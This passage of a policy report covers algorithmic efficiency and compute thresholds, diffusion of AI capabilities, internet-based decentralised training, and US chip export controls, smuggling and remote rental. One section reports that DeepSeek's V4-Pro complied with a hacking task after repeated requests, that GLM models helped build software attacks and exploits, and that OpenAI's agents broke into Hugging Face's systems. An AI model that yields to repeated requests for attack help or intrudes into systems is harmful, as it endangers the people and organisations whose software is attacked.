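after *t* years. The time until it takes some smaller amount *C* is log(*C*₀ ÷ *C*) ÷ log *r*. The table applies this to a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. The last column uses the 5.7 × 10²² FLOP that trained EngGPT2, the €500,000 model described earlier.

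| Yearly improvement, *r* | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until EngGPT2's compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

The middle value is the estimate in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which separates the effects of more compute and better software on frontier models' scores. The other two are the ends of the range Peter Barnett cites from published work.

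Published estimates of *r* differ partly because researchers hold different measures of performance constant. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) measured how well models predict text and found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level had halved about every eight months, which makes *r* a little under 3. Benchmark scores also reflect what developers do after a model has learned to predict text, such as teaching it to reason or training it on a rival's outputs, so estimates based on them tend to be higher. They rise further if developers tune models to the benchmarks.

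The result also depends on which models are compared. Less than six months after GPT-5's release, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, against GPT-5's 150, with an estimated eleventh of the training compute. This pair alone would imply an *r* above 100. But Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, and GPT-5 may have used an unusually large amount of compute for its score.

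There may also be no single value of *r*. Ho argues that some inventions, including the transformer, save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead measures the price of running a model at a given benchmark level, and finds that it falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Cheaper chips and price competition contribute to that fall, so the figure isn't an estimate of *r*.

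Any positive rate of progress weakens a *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model. Suppose a rule covers training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, so developers could reach the capability without coming under the rule after about two years if *r* is 3, fifteen months if it is 6, and seven months if it is 60. To keep the capability covered, the regulator would have to divide the threshold by *r* every year, which would bring more and more harmless models under the rule.

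Peter Barnett thinks a ban on large training runs could last more than a few months only if governments also restricted some research. They would have to stop people from improving general-purpose algorithms and from learning to train dangerous models on many small, unmonitored clusters. He suggests interviewing researchers regularly to check compliance, and accepts that enforcement may be difficult. A threshold for the size of training runs stays useful for longer if its purpose is to identify the first models with a new capability. The largest runs usually produce these models, so a regulator could keep the threshold unchanged or even raise it.

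### Wider access and a higher frontier

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown (2023) showed in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that improvements in compute efficiency help leaders and followers at once. Through what they call the *access effect*, more actors can afford a given capability. Through the *performance effect*, every actor gets more capability from the compute it already has.

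Suppose a leader can train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and a follower with 10²⁵, and training becomes *r* = 6 times more efficient each year. After a year, the follower can train a model that would previously have taken 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the leader can train one that would have taken 6 × 10²⁷. After 2.6 years, the follower can match the leader's original model, but the leader can use the new methods too and still has a hundred times as much compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the largest investors will usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. They want these companies to test for dangers and share what they find, and governments to prepare for the capabilities to spread.

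A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute that relied only on algorithmic progress would be about 15 months behind if *r* is 6, but the measured lags are mostly 4 to 7 months. Distillation and the followers' own purchases of chips probably explain part of the difference, and benchmarks that overstate followers' capabilities may explain some of the rest. Ho expects the gap to widen in the next few years if leaders can run more AI systems as researchers than anyone else, and if export controls keep Chinese developers short of chips.

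Whether a constant lead offers any protection depends on the danger. A leader's stronger model can find and repair flaws before a weaker model exploits them. A lead is less useful against harms that require only a fixed level of capability, such as designing a pathogen, because once many people have reached that level, the leader's further progress doesn't take the capability away from them.

### A reason to give up control, or time to prepare

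Peter Barnett argues that the spread of AI capability is a reason to restrict training while governments still can. A finished model can run on a few GPUs, so a government that failed to prevent the training of a dangerous one would have to monitor a vast number of small machines. He considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. People who think advanced AI is inevitable instead take the spread of technology as evidence that restriction is futile.

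Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, opposes long-term restrictions on access as a way to prevent most AI misuse. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that as a capability becomes cheaper, keeping it from people requires ever more intrusive surveillance. But the leaders nearly always reach a capability well before it becomes cheap. She calls this interval an *adaptation buffer*, and wants governments and companies to use it to build defences against that capability.

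In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour *resilience*, a society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it, and would put most defences outside the AI model. An email provider, for example, can filter fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. They also fear that restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They expect the economy to take decades to absorb AI, which leaves time to adapt. However, a criminal can use a new open-weight model on the day it appears.

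The measured lags suggest a real but short buffer. AISI describes it as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others have similar capabilities without the same safeguards. Safeguards do little once a model's weights are public. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers repeated the request until it complied. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop attacks on software.

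Attackers can also learn about flaws from the fixes for them. Software projects often publish the code of a security fix before every user has the update, and the code shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders must therefore find flaws early and also shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it.

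Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, believes the systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week and hospitals can't adapt that quickly.

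Developers can lengthen the buffer. The lags above start from a model's public release, so a company that warns defenders while it is still testing gives them extra weeks. An open-weight developer can also delay public release, as Z.ai did when it first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. For biological threats, even a long buffer may be too short. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, which was exceptionally fast, and most people waited months longer for a dose.

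## Training AI across the internet

Everyone who downloads open weights depends on a developer that once had enough chips in one place to train the model. *Internet-based training* would remove that dependence by letting many parties pool their computers to train one model over ordinary internet links. If this worked for frontier models, governments could no longer oversee their training by watching a few large data centres.

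In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) call a training run *distributed* if one organisation coordinates it across several distant sites, and *decentralised* if a community provides the computers and no central body coordinates them. Large companies already do distributed training. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. No network is fully decentralised yet, though several aim to be.

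### Why training needs fast links

The simplest way to train a model on many machines is data parallelism, which gives each machine a full copy of the model and a different share of the text. For each batch of text, every machine calculates how it would adjust each parameter, and the machines then average their adjustments so that all the copies stay identical.

Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way over home connections would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). In each exchange, a machine has to send and receive a 32-bit adjustment for each of the model's 671 billion parameters, which comes to about 43 trillion bits. A typical home connection uploads 60 million bits per second, so one exchange would take about eight days. The full training run needs about 235,000 exchanges.

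A company that links its own data centres can lay fibre between them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical ten-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. The 4,800 kilometres of fibre linking the sites would carry 100 million times as much data per second as a home internet connection. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can find enough power for them, because linked sites need more permits and have more points of failure.

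Governments could still find such sites. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say that only around a dozen companies own data centres that could supply a frontier run, even across several locations. Laying the fibre would also be hard to hide. Linking data centres helps the leading companies get around power shortages, but it doesn't put them beyond a government's reach.

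### Ways to communicate less

Internet links are slow, so training over them requires methods that exchange less data. In DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each machine trains alone for many steps between exchanges. In the simplest version of this idea, every machine starts from the same parameters, *θ*. Machine *r* trains its own version, *θ*ᵣ, and the network then replaces *θ* with the average of all the versions. The researchers trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance. Exchanging data 500 times less often would cut the 5,000 years to about ten.

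DiLoCo performs worse as the number of copies of the model grows. Going from one copy to eight lowers performance as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. Nobody has tested DiLoCo with 10,000 copies, but if every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run of that size would need about six times as much compute as a run in a data centre to reach the same result.

Participants can also compress what they send by rounding each adjustment to fewer bits or sending only the largest adjustments. Covenant-72B, the largest finished run with published details, did both. Its participants sent one adjustment in 64, using 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. Sending all 64 at 32 bits each would have taken 2,048 bits, so this reduced the data 146-fold. Each machine stored what it had left out and added most of it to the next update, so small adjustments were delayed rather than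 lost. Epoch AI considers the loss of quality from such methods modest, but developers have not tried many of them at scale or in combination.

A single gaming GPU can't hold a full copy of a large model, so pipeline parallelism gives each machine a few of the model's layers. Each machine does its part of the calculation and passes the result to the machine with the next layers. Corrections later travel back along the same route. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the data that machines exchange but quadruples the arithmetic, so machines training larger models spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data. Pluralis Research, a start-up, has found a way to compress the data they exchange up to 100-fold.

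Splitting a model across machines slows training and makes the system fragile. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes a trial by the company Macrocosmos in which separate machines trained about 65% as fast as machines in a single data centre would have. They also spent 18% of the time synchronising, so overall they ran at roughly half the speed. A machine that drops out takes part of the model with it, so the network has to keep spare copies of every part.

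Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good answers, is the stage of training best suited to slow connections. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. Different machines can generate attempts without communicating with one another. They download new weights from time to time and upload only text. To avoid waiting, they often use weights two to five steps out of date. The training machines must then process each attempt again with the current weights, which takes extra compute.

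### What people have trained so far

The table lists the main runs that trained a model from scratch over the internet. The compute figures assume six operations per parameter for each token of text, which reproduces Epoch AI's estimate for INTELLECT-1. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Tokens of text | Compute (FLOP) | Result |
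|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 33% on MMLU |
| Consilience 40B (Nous Research) | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67% on MMLU |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8 billion | 532 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | Test of efficiency and stability |
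| Orion-100B (Macrocosmos) | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | Stopped after two days |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | Test of new software |

INTELLECT-1 took about as much compute as EngGPT2, the €500,000 model described earlier. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained at about the same time with similar compute. Its capability was therefore normal for the compute used, but it is several times larger than it needed to be, which makes it more expensive to run.

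Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that training over the internet can produce a competent model. The paper *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compares it with models that companies and researchers trained in data centres. Meta's Llama 2 70B, trained on about twice as much text as Covenant-72B, and LLM360's K2, with 65 billion parameters, both scored 66% on MMLU. Covenant-72B did slightly worse than both on some tests of common sense. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models were trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of slow connections. They also ran the rival models' tests themselves, and the version of Consilience they tested did no better than guessing on MMLU.

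Meta had released Llama 2 in July 2023, more than two and a half years earlier. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024. Open-weight models from companies, by contrast, trail the frontier by about four to seven months. Anyone who wants a strong model that no company can switch off is therefore much better off downloading GLM-5.3 than joining a network to train one.

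The internet connections in the Covenant-72B run may also have been better than those in an ordinary home. Lidin and colleagues report that participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then took 70 seconds to synchronise, at download speeds of up to 500 megabits per second. But their other figures imply that each of 20 participants had to download about 37 gigabytes per synchronisation, which would take ten minutes at that speed. The 500-megabit limit may have applied to each GPU separately, which could explain the difference.

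Pluralis has come closer to using ordinary people's hardware, training a model with 7.5 billion parameters on more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs around the world. That run ended in September 2025 after 36.6 billion tokens, according to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, which also describes the company's two runs in the table. Pluralis' 8B model of May 2026 was trained on nearly 15 times as much text, but only half as much as INTELLECT-1.

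Some developers claim to have trained larger models. 0G Labs (2026) says it trained one with 107 billion parameters in July 2025, using technology developed with China Mobile. The claim comes from a press release that disparages Covenant-72B, and in March 2026 the company began training the model again in public so that others could verify it. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Is About To Break Its Own AI Record Again* mentions a trial of a 176-billion-parameter model that had run for about 140 steps. A model's size is a poor guide to its ability if it has barely been trained. Orion-100B, for example, has more parameters than Covenant-72B but processed a thousandth as much text.

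Companies have also used networks to refine models that others had trained. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning on more than 800 machines to refine QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that trained the model. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 did worse than the original model, though they say the cause may be reinforcement learning in general rather than the use of scattered machines. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports better results from a 36-billion-parameter model that the company refined entirely over its own network. The company says this model nearly matched its earlier one, which had 70 billion parameters.

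Both projects began with weights that a company had published. If companies stopped publishing weights, the networks would have to build on models like Covenant-72B. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, its larger successor to INTELLECT-2, on a conventional cluster, which suggests that even a pioneer of internet-based training prefers a data centre when it can get one.

### Paying strangers and checking their work

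A company can trust its own machines, but an open network has to reward useful work from strangers and reject work that is faulty, copied or malicious. When Macrocosmos opened its network in June 2025, overload and deliberate attacks brought it down almost immediately.

Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that issues a cryptocurrency called TAO. (Such coins are also called tokens, but they have nothing to do with tokens of text.) Bittensor shares new coins among projects known as subnets, which use them to pay contributors. In the Covenant run, software called Gauntlet decided whose work counted:

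1. Each participant trained on text that Gauntlet had assigned to it and uploaded a compressed update.
2. A validator ran quick checks on every update. For a sample of participants, it also measured how much the update improved the model's predictions on small batches of text.
3. The validator compared the improvement on the participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text. If the update helped more with the other text, the participant had probably copied someone else's work, and its score fell.
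4. Gauntlet kept a running ranking of participants, so that one lucky or unlucky batch would not decide their score.
5. The network combined the best updates, up to 20 per round, after scaling down any that were abnormally large.

On average, 24 participants submitted updates in each round, and the network used updates from about 17 of them. At least 70 took part at some point. Participants didn't need permission to join, but each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Cruz, whose company runs a rival network, says renting them costs about $50 an hour and argues that almost nobody could afford to take part.

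A contest called Teutonic avoids checking individual updates. Each challenger copies the current best model, trains it further and submits the result, which replaces the champion if it predicts text significantly better. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live* reports that the champion's owner receives all of the subnet's coins until someone else wins the title. According to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, a 70-day contest in the summer of 2026 produced a model with 10 billion parameters. Only 203 of 2,163 challenges succeeded, and the rest contributed nothing to the final model. Challengers train separately, so the contest doesn't pool many owners' computers into one larger machine. The organisers have announced plans for a trillion-parameter model.

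Payment in coins creates its own weaknesses. In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, said that the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves had cut off the company's coin payments and effectively controlled the three-person group that approves changes to the network (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'*, 2026). The price of Bittensor's coin, TAO, fell 15% within two hours, which reduced the value of every contributor's pay. Steeves denied suspending the payments but did not respond to the claim that he controlled the network (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*).

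Whichever of them is right, the Covenant run had other central points. Participants exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company, and relied on a validator to choose which updates to use. A court or government could have interrupted the run at either point, as with Napster's servers. Later networks could replace both, though the new design might be slower.

New coins also fund training only while people will buy them. Pluralis hopes to pay contributors from the finished model's income instead (Pluralis' *A Third Path*). That would make large runs easier to finance if customers wanted the model, but the model would have to compete with much better ones from companies.

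### How large such runs could become

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest internet-based runs used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as Grok 4. However, they had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs were growing about fivefold. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 each year and would close after

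log 1,000 ÷ log 4 ≈ 5.0 years,

or around the end of 2030. Epoch AI gives five and a half years, which would fit a gap of about 2,000.

Advocates often cite this growth. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) calls decentralised networks a third competitor to the United States and China that is catching up faster than either. But rapid growth is easier from a tiny base, and the growth may already have slowed. Covenant-72B began training in September 2025, according to Templar's *Checkpoint One*, and finished the following March. If compute had kept growing 20-fold a year, a record run six months later would have used more than four times as much as Covenant-72B. Pluralis-13B, in September 2026, used about a hundredth as much as Covenant-72B. However, six months is a short time, and Pluralis was testing software rather than trying to set a record, so growth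 could resume.

To continue the trend, networks would need far more computers. One of two precedents Epoch AI considers for how many they might gather is Folding@home, in which volunteers lent spare computing time to simulate proteins. At its peak in 2020, it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, about 35 times the speed of the Covenant run, judging by that run's reported batch sizes and timings. Training for 100 days at Folding@home's peak speed would provide about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to GPT-4. Kryś and colleagues warn that protein simulation differs so much from AI training that the figure gives only a rough idea of scale.

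Bitcoin shows how much more people contribute when they expect to be paid. Epoch AI values the network's machines and buildings at about $30 billion, which would buy an AI data centre capable of a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Miners can't train models on their existing machines, so the comparison only indicates how much money a similar incentive might attract. In *Decentralized Training Looms*, Long (2024), who works for Pluralis, also used Bitcoin to argue that paid networks could gather more computing power than any company. Bitcoin mining used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, while the chips Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would have used about a quarter of a gigawatt. Companies have since planned single sites of several gigawatts.

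These ceilings make the five-year estimate look implausible. If the two trends met at the end of 2030, a frontier run would take about 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, some 500 times as much as a network the size of Bitcoin could provide. Better chips would raise the ceiling, but probably not by that much in five years. Epoch AI suggests that the networks' rapid growth could last three to six years, making their runs 50 to 5,000 times larger. At 20-fold growth a year, that increase would take only 1.3 to 2.8 years. The networks would then reach the limit while still well behind the frontier, unless frontier growth slowed too.

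Epoch AI likewise doubts that internet-based runs will reach the frontier this decade, though it thinks they could become much larger. In principle, enough chips exist for this. At the time of its forecast, the world had the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s, and the largest data centres each held less than 2% of them. But owners can rent good chips to AI companies, so a network has to offer them more than those companies do or find chips that nobody else wants.

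### What this would change for governments

The methods that help volunteers train over slow links also help large companies. Kryś and colleagues expect these companies to adopt any useful improvement and to stay ahead because they own far more chips. For the same reason, they think export controls on chips will remain relevant. Low-communication training lets people use scattered chips together, but it doesn't reduce the number they need and may slightly increase it. For now, these methods probably do more to speed up frontier development, by making it easier for leading companies to find enough electricity, than to help outsiders catch up.

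Internet-based training could matter more for diffusion. Kryś and colleagues point out that it would provide another source of freely available models if companies stopped publishing weights. These models might be years behind the frontier, but as training a given capability takes less compute, the networks would eventually be able to train models with dangerous capabilities, even if the networks stopped growing.

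Training would also become harder to detect. An inspector can recognise a large data centre by its size and electricity use, but a participant in the Covenant run needed only eight chips. Sites that small could be as hard to find as China's underground Bitcoin mines. Kryś and colleagues expect decentralised training to make compute thresholds harder to enforce, and Peter Barnett proposes that governments restrict research on it. Transformer adds that detection may become harder as reinforcement learning takes up more of a model's training, because reinforcement learning needs less communication and could reduce the need for large sites and new fibre.

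Kryś and colleagues' most serious concern is that nobody might be able to switch off a dangerous system. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a large scale usually rents chips in a data centre, whose owner can refuse service. In a fully peer-to-peer network, the participants' own computers would coordinate the work and replace any machine that dropped out. A government would have no single operator to give orders to, whether the network was training or running a model. The networks described above still have operators, so the concern is about what their developers are trying to build.

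Kryś and colleagues recommend asking how much risk such networks add to what people can already do with other models. They don't conclude that governments should suppress the networks, and think intervention may be unnecessary if the networks stay far behind the frontier and defences improve in time. They also think a network that many people own could make power over AI less concentrated, and that hospitals or car owners might let a model learn from private records that never leave their own computers. Access to those records could give the networks an advantage that doesn't depend on having more chips than the leading companies, although somebody would still have to persuade the owners to take part.

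## Control through chips, and the trade that weakens it

Developers who train over the internet still need chips, so a government that restricts the supply can slow even those it can't find. The United States has used export controls to try to slow China's AI developers since October 2022. These controls are the main real-world test of whether chips can serve as a *chokepoint*, a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls the product.

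### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Sastry and colleagues favour governing AI through compute partly because they rate it high on four properties, and don't rate data, algorithms or skilled people high on any of them. Compute is quantifiable (easy to count), excludable (an owner can deny others its use) and detectable (large clusters of chips fill big buildings and draw a lot of power), and very few companies can make the chips.

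Smaller clusters are harder to detect. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power demand of the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's consumption. That is roughly 670 watts per H100-equivalent (the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip). A cluster of 100,000 would draw at least 67 megawatts, which a grid operator would notice, while a cluster of eight would draw about as much as a few household appliances.

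The supply chain has four especially narrow stages. High-bandwidth memory, the third in the table, consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | The only maker |
| Fabrication of advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | TSMC had about 90% of advanced contract manufacturing in 2020 |
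| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Nearly all of the world's supply |
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD (United States), Huawei (China) | Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs in about 2023 |

Nvidia's share of the GPU market overstates its control of AI chips, because Google designs its own AI chips, which are not GPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's chips have the computing power of almost 4 million H100s, about a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But Google also depends on the earlier stages of the supply chain. A newcomer would struggle to replace the suppliers there, because these lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

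Chips are easiest to control before they leave the factory. Peter Barnett argues that governments could track newly made chips much more easily than those already sold, and that smuggled chips may leave no formal records. Sastry and colleagues warn that restrictions encourage smuggling and push other countries to build their own supply chains. They propose exempting small-scale computing from controls, partly to protect privacy.

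### American controls and Chinese refusals

The first rules, issued on 7 October 2022, restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The chip limits depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. A year later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap by switching to performance density, a chip's computing speed relative to its area. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, BIS also extended its licensing requirements to 43 countries and restricted more chipmaking equipment, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch rules. The United States needs such allies because some of the most important suppliers are abroad.

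Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. Chinese companies had bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, when Washington began to require licences in April 2025. Washington relented in July, but Beijing told companies to stop buying the chips because of security concerns. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that about 700,000 chips meant for China were left idle.

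In December 2025 President Trump went further and agreed to sales of the H200, which Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) describes as roughly six times more powerful than the H20. Nvidia's newer designs stayed off limits, but officials hoped access to the H200 would slow China's efforts to make its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. In January BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for such chips and began to judge each application. The conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) included a 25% tariff and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold for use in the United States.

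By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, or up to 750,000 in total, but the companies held back after guidance from Beijing (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) gives a similar account.

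Sales then rose. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. In November, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong and several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. These figures are hard to reconcile. If the $2.4 billion had paid for the whole stockpile, each chip would have cost $4,000, but an unofficial server with eight of them had sold for about $300,000 a year earlier. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stockpile as sales, or CNA's unnamed sources overstated it. On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these chips to China, but gave no reason.

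Many people in Washington feared that the H200 would help China too much. Beijing feared dependence on an American supplier, and for much of 2026 its refusal to accept the chip limited legal imports more than Washington's rules did.

American officials have also weighed the controls against other aims. In November 2025, after trade talks with China, BIS suspended for one year a rule that extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its lists (Swanson (2025), in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. A government can restrict chips because their supply is concentrated, but it may prefer to give up the restriction in exchange for something else.

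### Smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research group in Washington, used a probabilistic model based on known smuggling cases to estimate that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10% (CNAS, 2025). Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the estimate to 2025, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives another estimate.

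| Estimate by | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk, cited by Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. For the first, its researchers added up the allegations in indictments and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this figure to account for false claims and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. They assumed, drawing on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, that authorities and journalists had found about 25% of the trade, with a range of 10% to 80%.

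The estimate depends largely on what share of all smuggled chips the alleged ones are assumed to be. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China and made up 80% of the total, smugglers delivered about 190,000. The total would be 600,000 if they made up 25%, and 1.5 million if they made up 10%.

For the second method, the researchers multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold, then added an allowance for trade that bypassed them. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. Their agreement is encouraging, but the three estimates in the table are not independent, because the second method borrows heavily from CNAS's model and ChinaTalk also started from CNAS's figure.

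Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. In the larger, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware. The prosecutors allege that most of the servers went to China, but the indictment specifies only $510 million of hardware that went there. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips may not have gone to China.

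Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, told congressional investigators on 1 December that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had diverted no chips. According to Gregory Meeks, a Democratic congressman, Huang acknowledged under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. Nvidia says it stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 without having received a formal warning from the government (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Members of both parties want to know whether officials had suspicions and failed to share them.

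Trade statistics offer a separate way to estimate chip smuggling. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*). Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though countries' trade records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling.

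If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smuggling supplied about a third of China's AI compute but only about 3% of the world's. It also grew from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The total is similar to what SpaceXAI owned at the time, but it was spread across many buyers, and some sellers described orders of only a few hundred chips. Smuggling on this scale could supply many medium-sized projects, but a single developer would find it much harder to gather enough smuggled chips to train a frontier model.

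### Rented chips

Chinese companies also appeared free to rent abroad the chips they could not legally buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as direct sales to China fell. In January 2025 Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of several cloud companies, including Oracle and Google.

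Nobody has published a reliable total for how much US compute Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents were available to rent worldwide, out of some 20 million sold from 2022 to 2025. If Chinese companies rented even 5% of those 9 million, they had the use of 450,000, about two-thirds of Epoch AI's estimate for smuggling.

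In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted Chinese companies' remote access to controlled chips. Suppliers and data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence to provide these companies with more computing power from such chips than the equivalent of about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). The rule also requires licences for most chips going to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. It covers chips already installed abroad (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)).

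Existing providers have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so the rule can't have had much effect yet. It may face a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, and had supported a bill that would let it restrict such sales.

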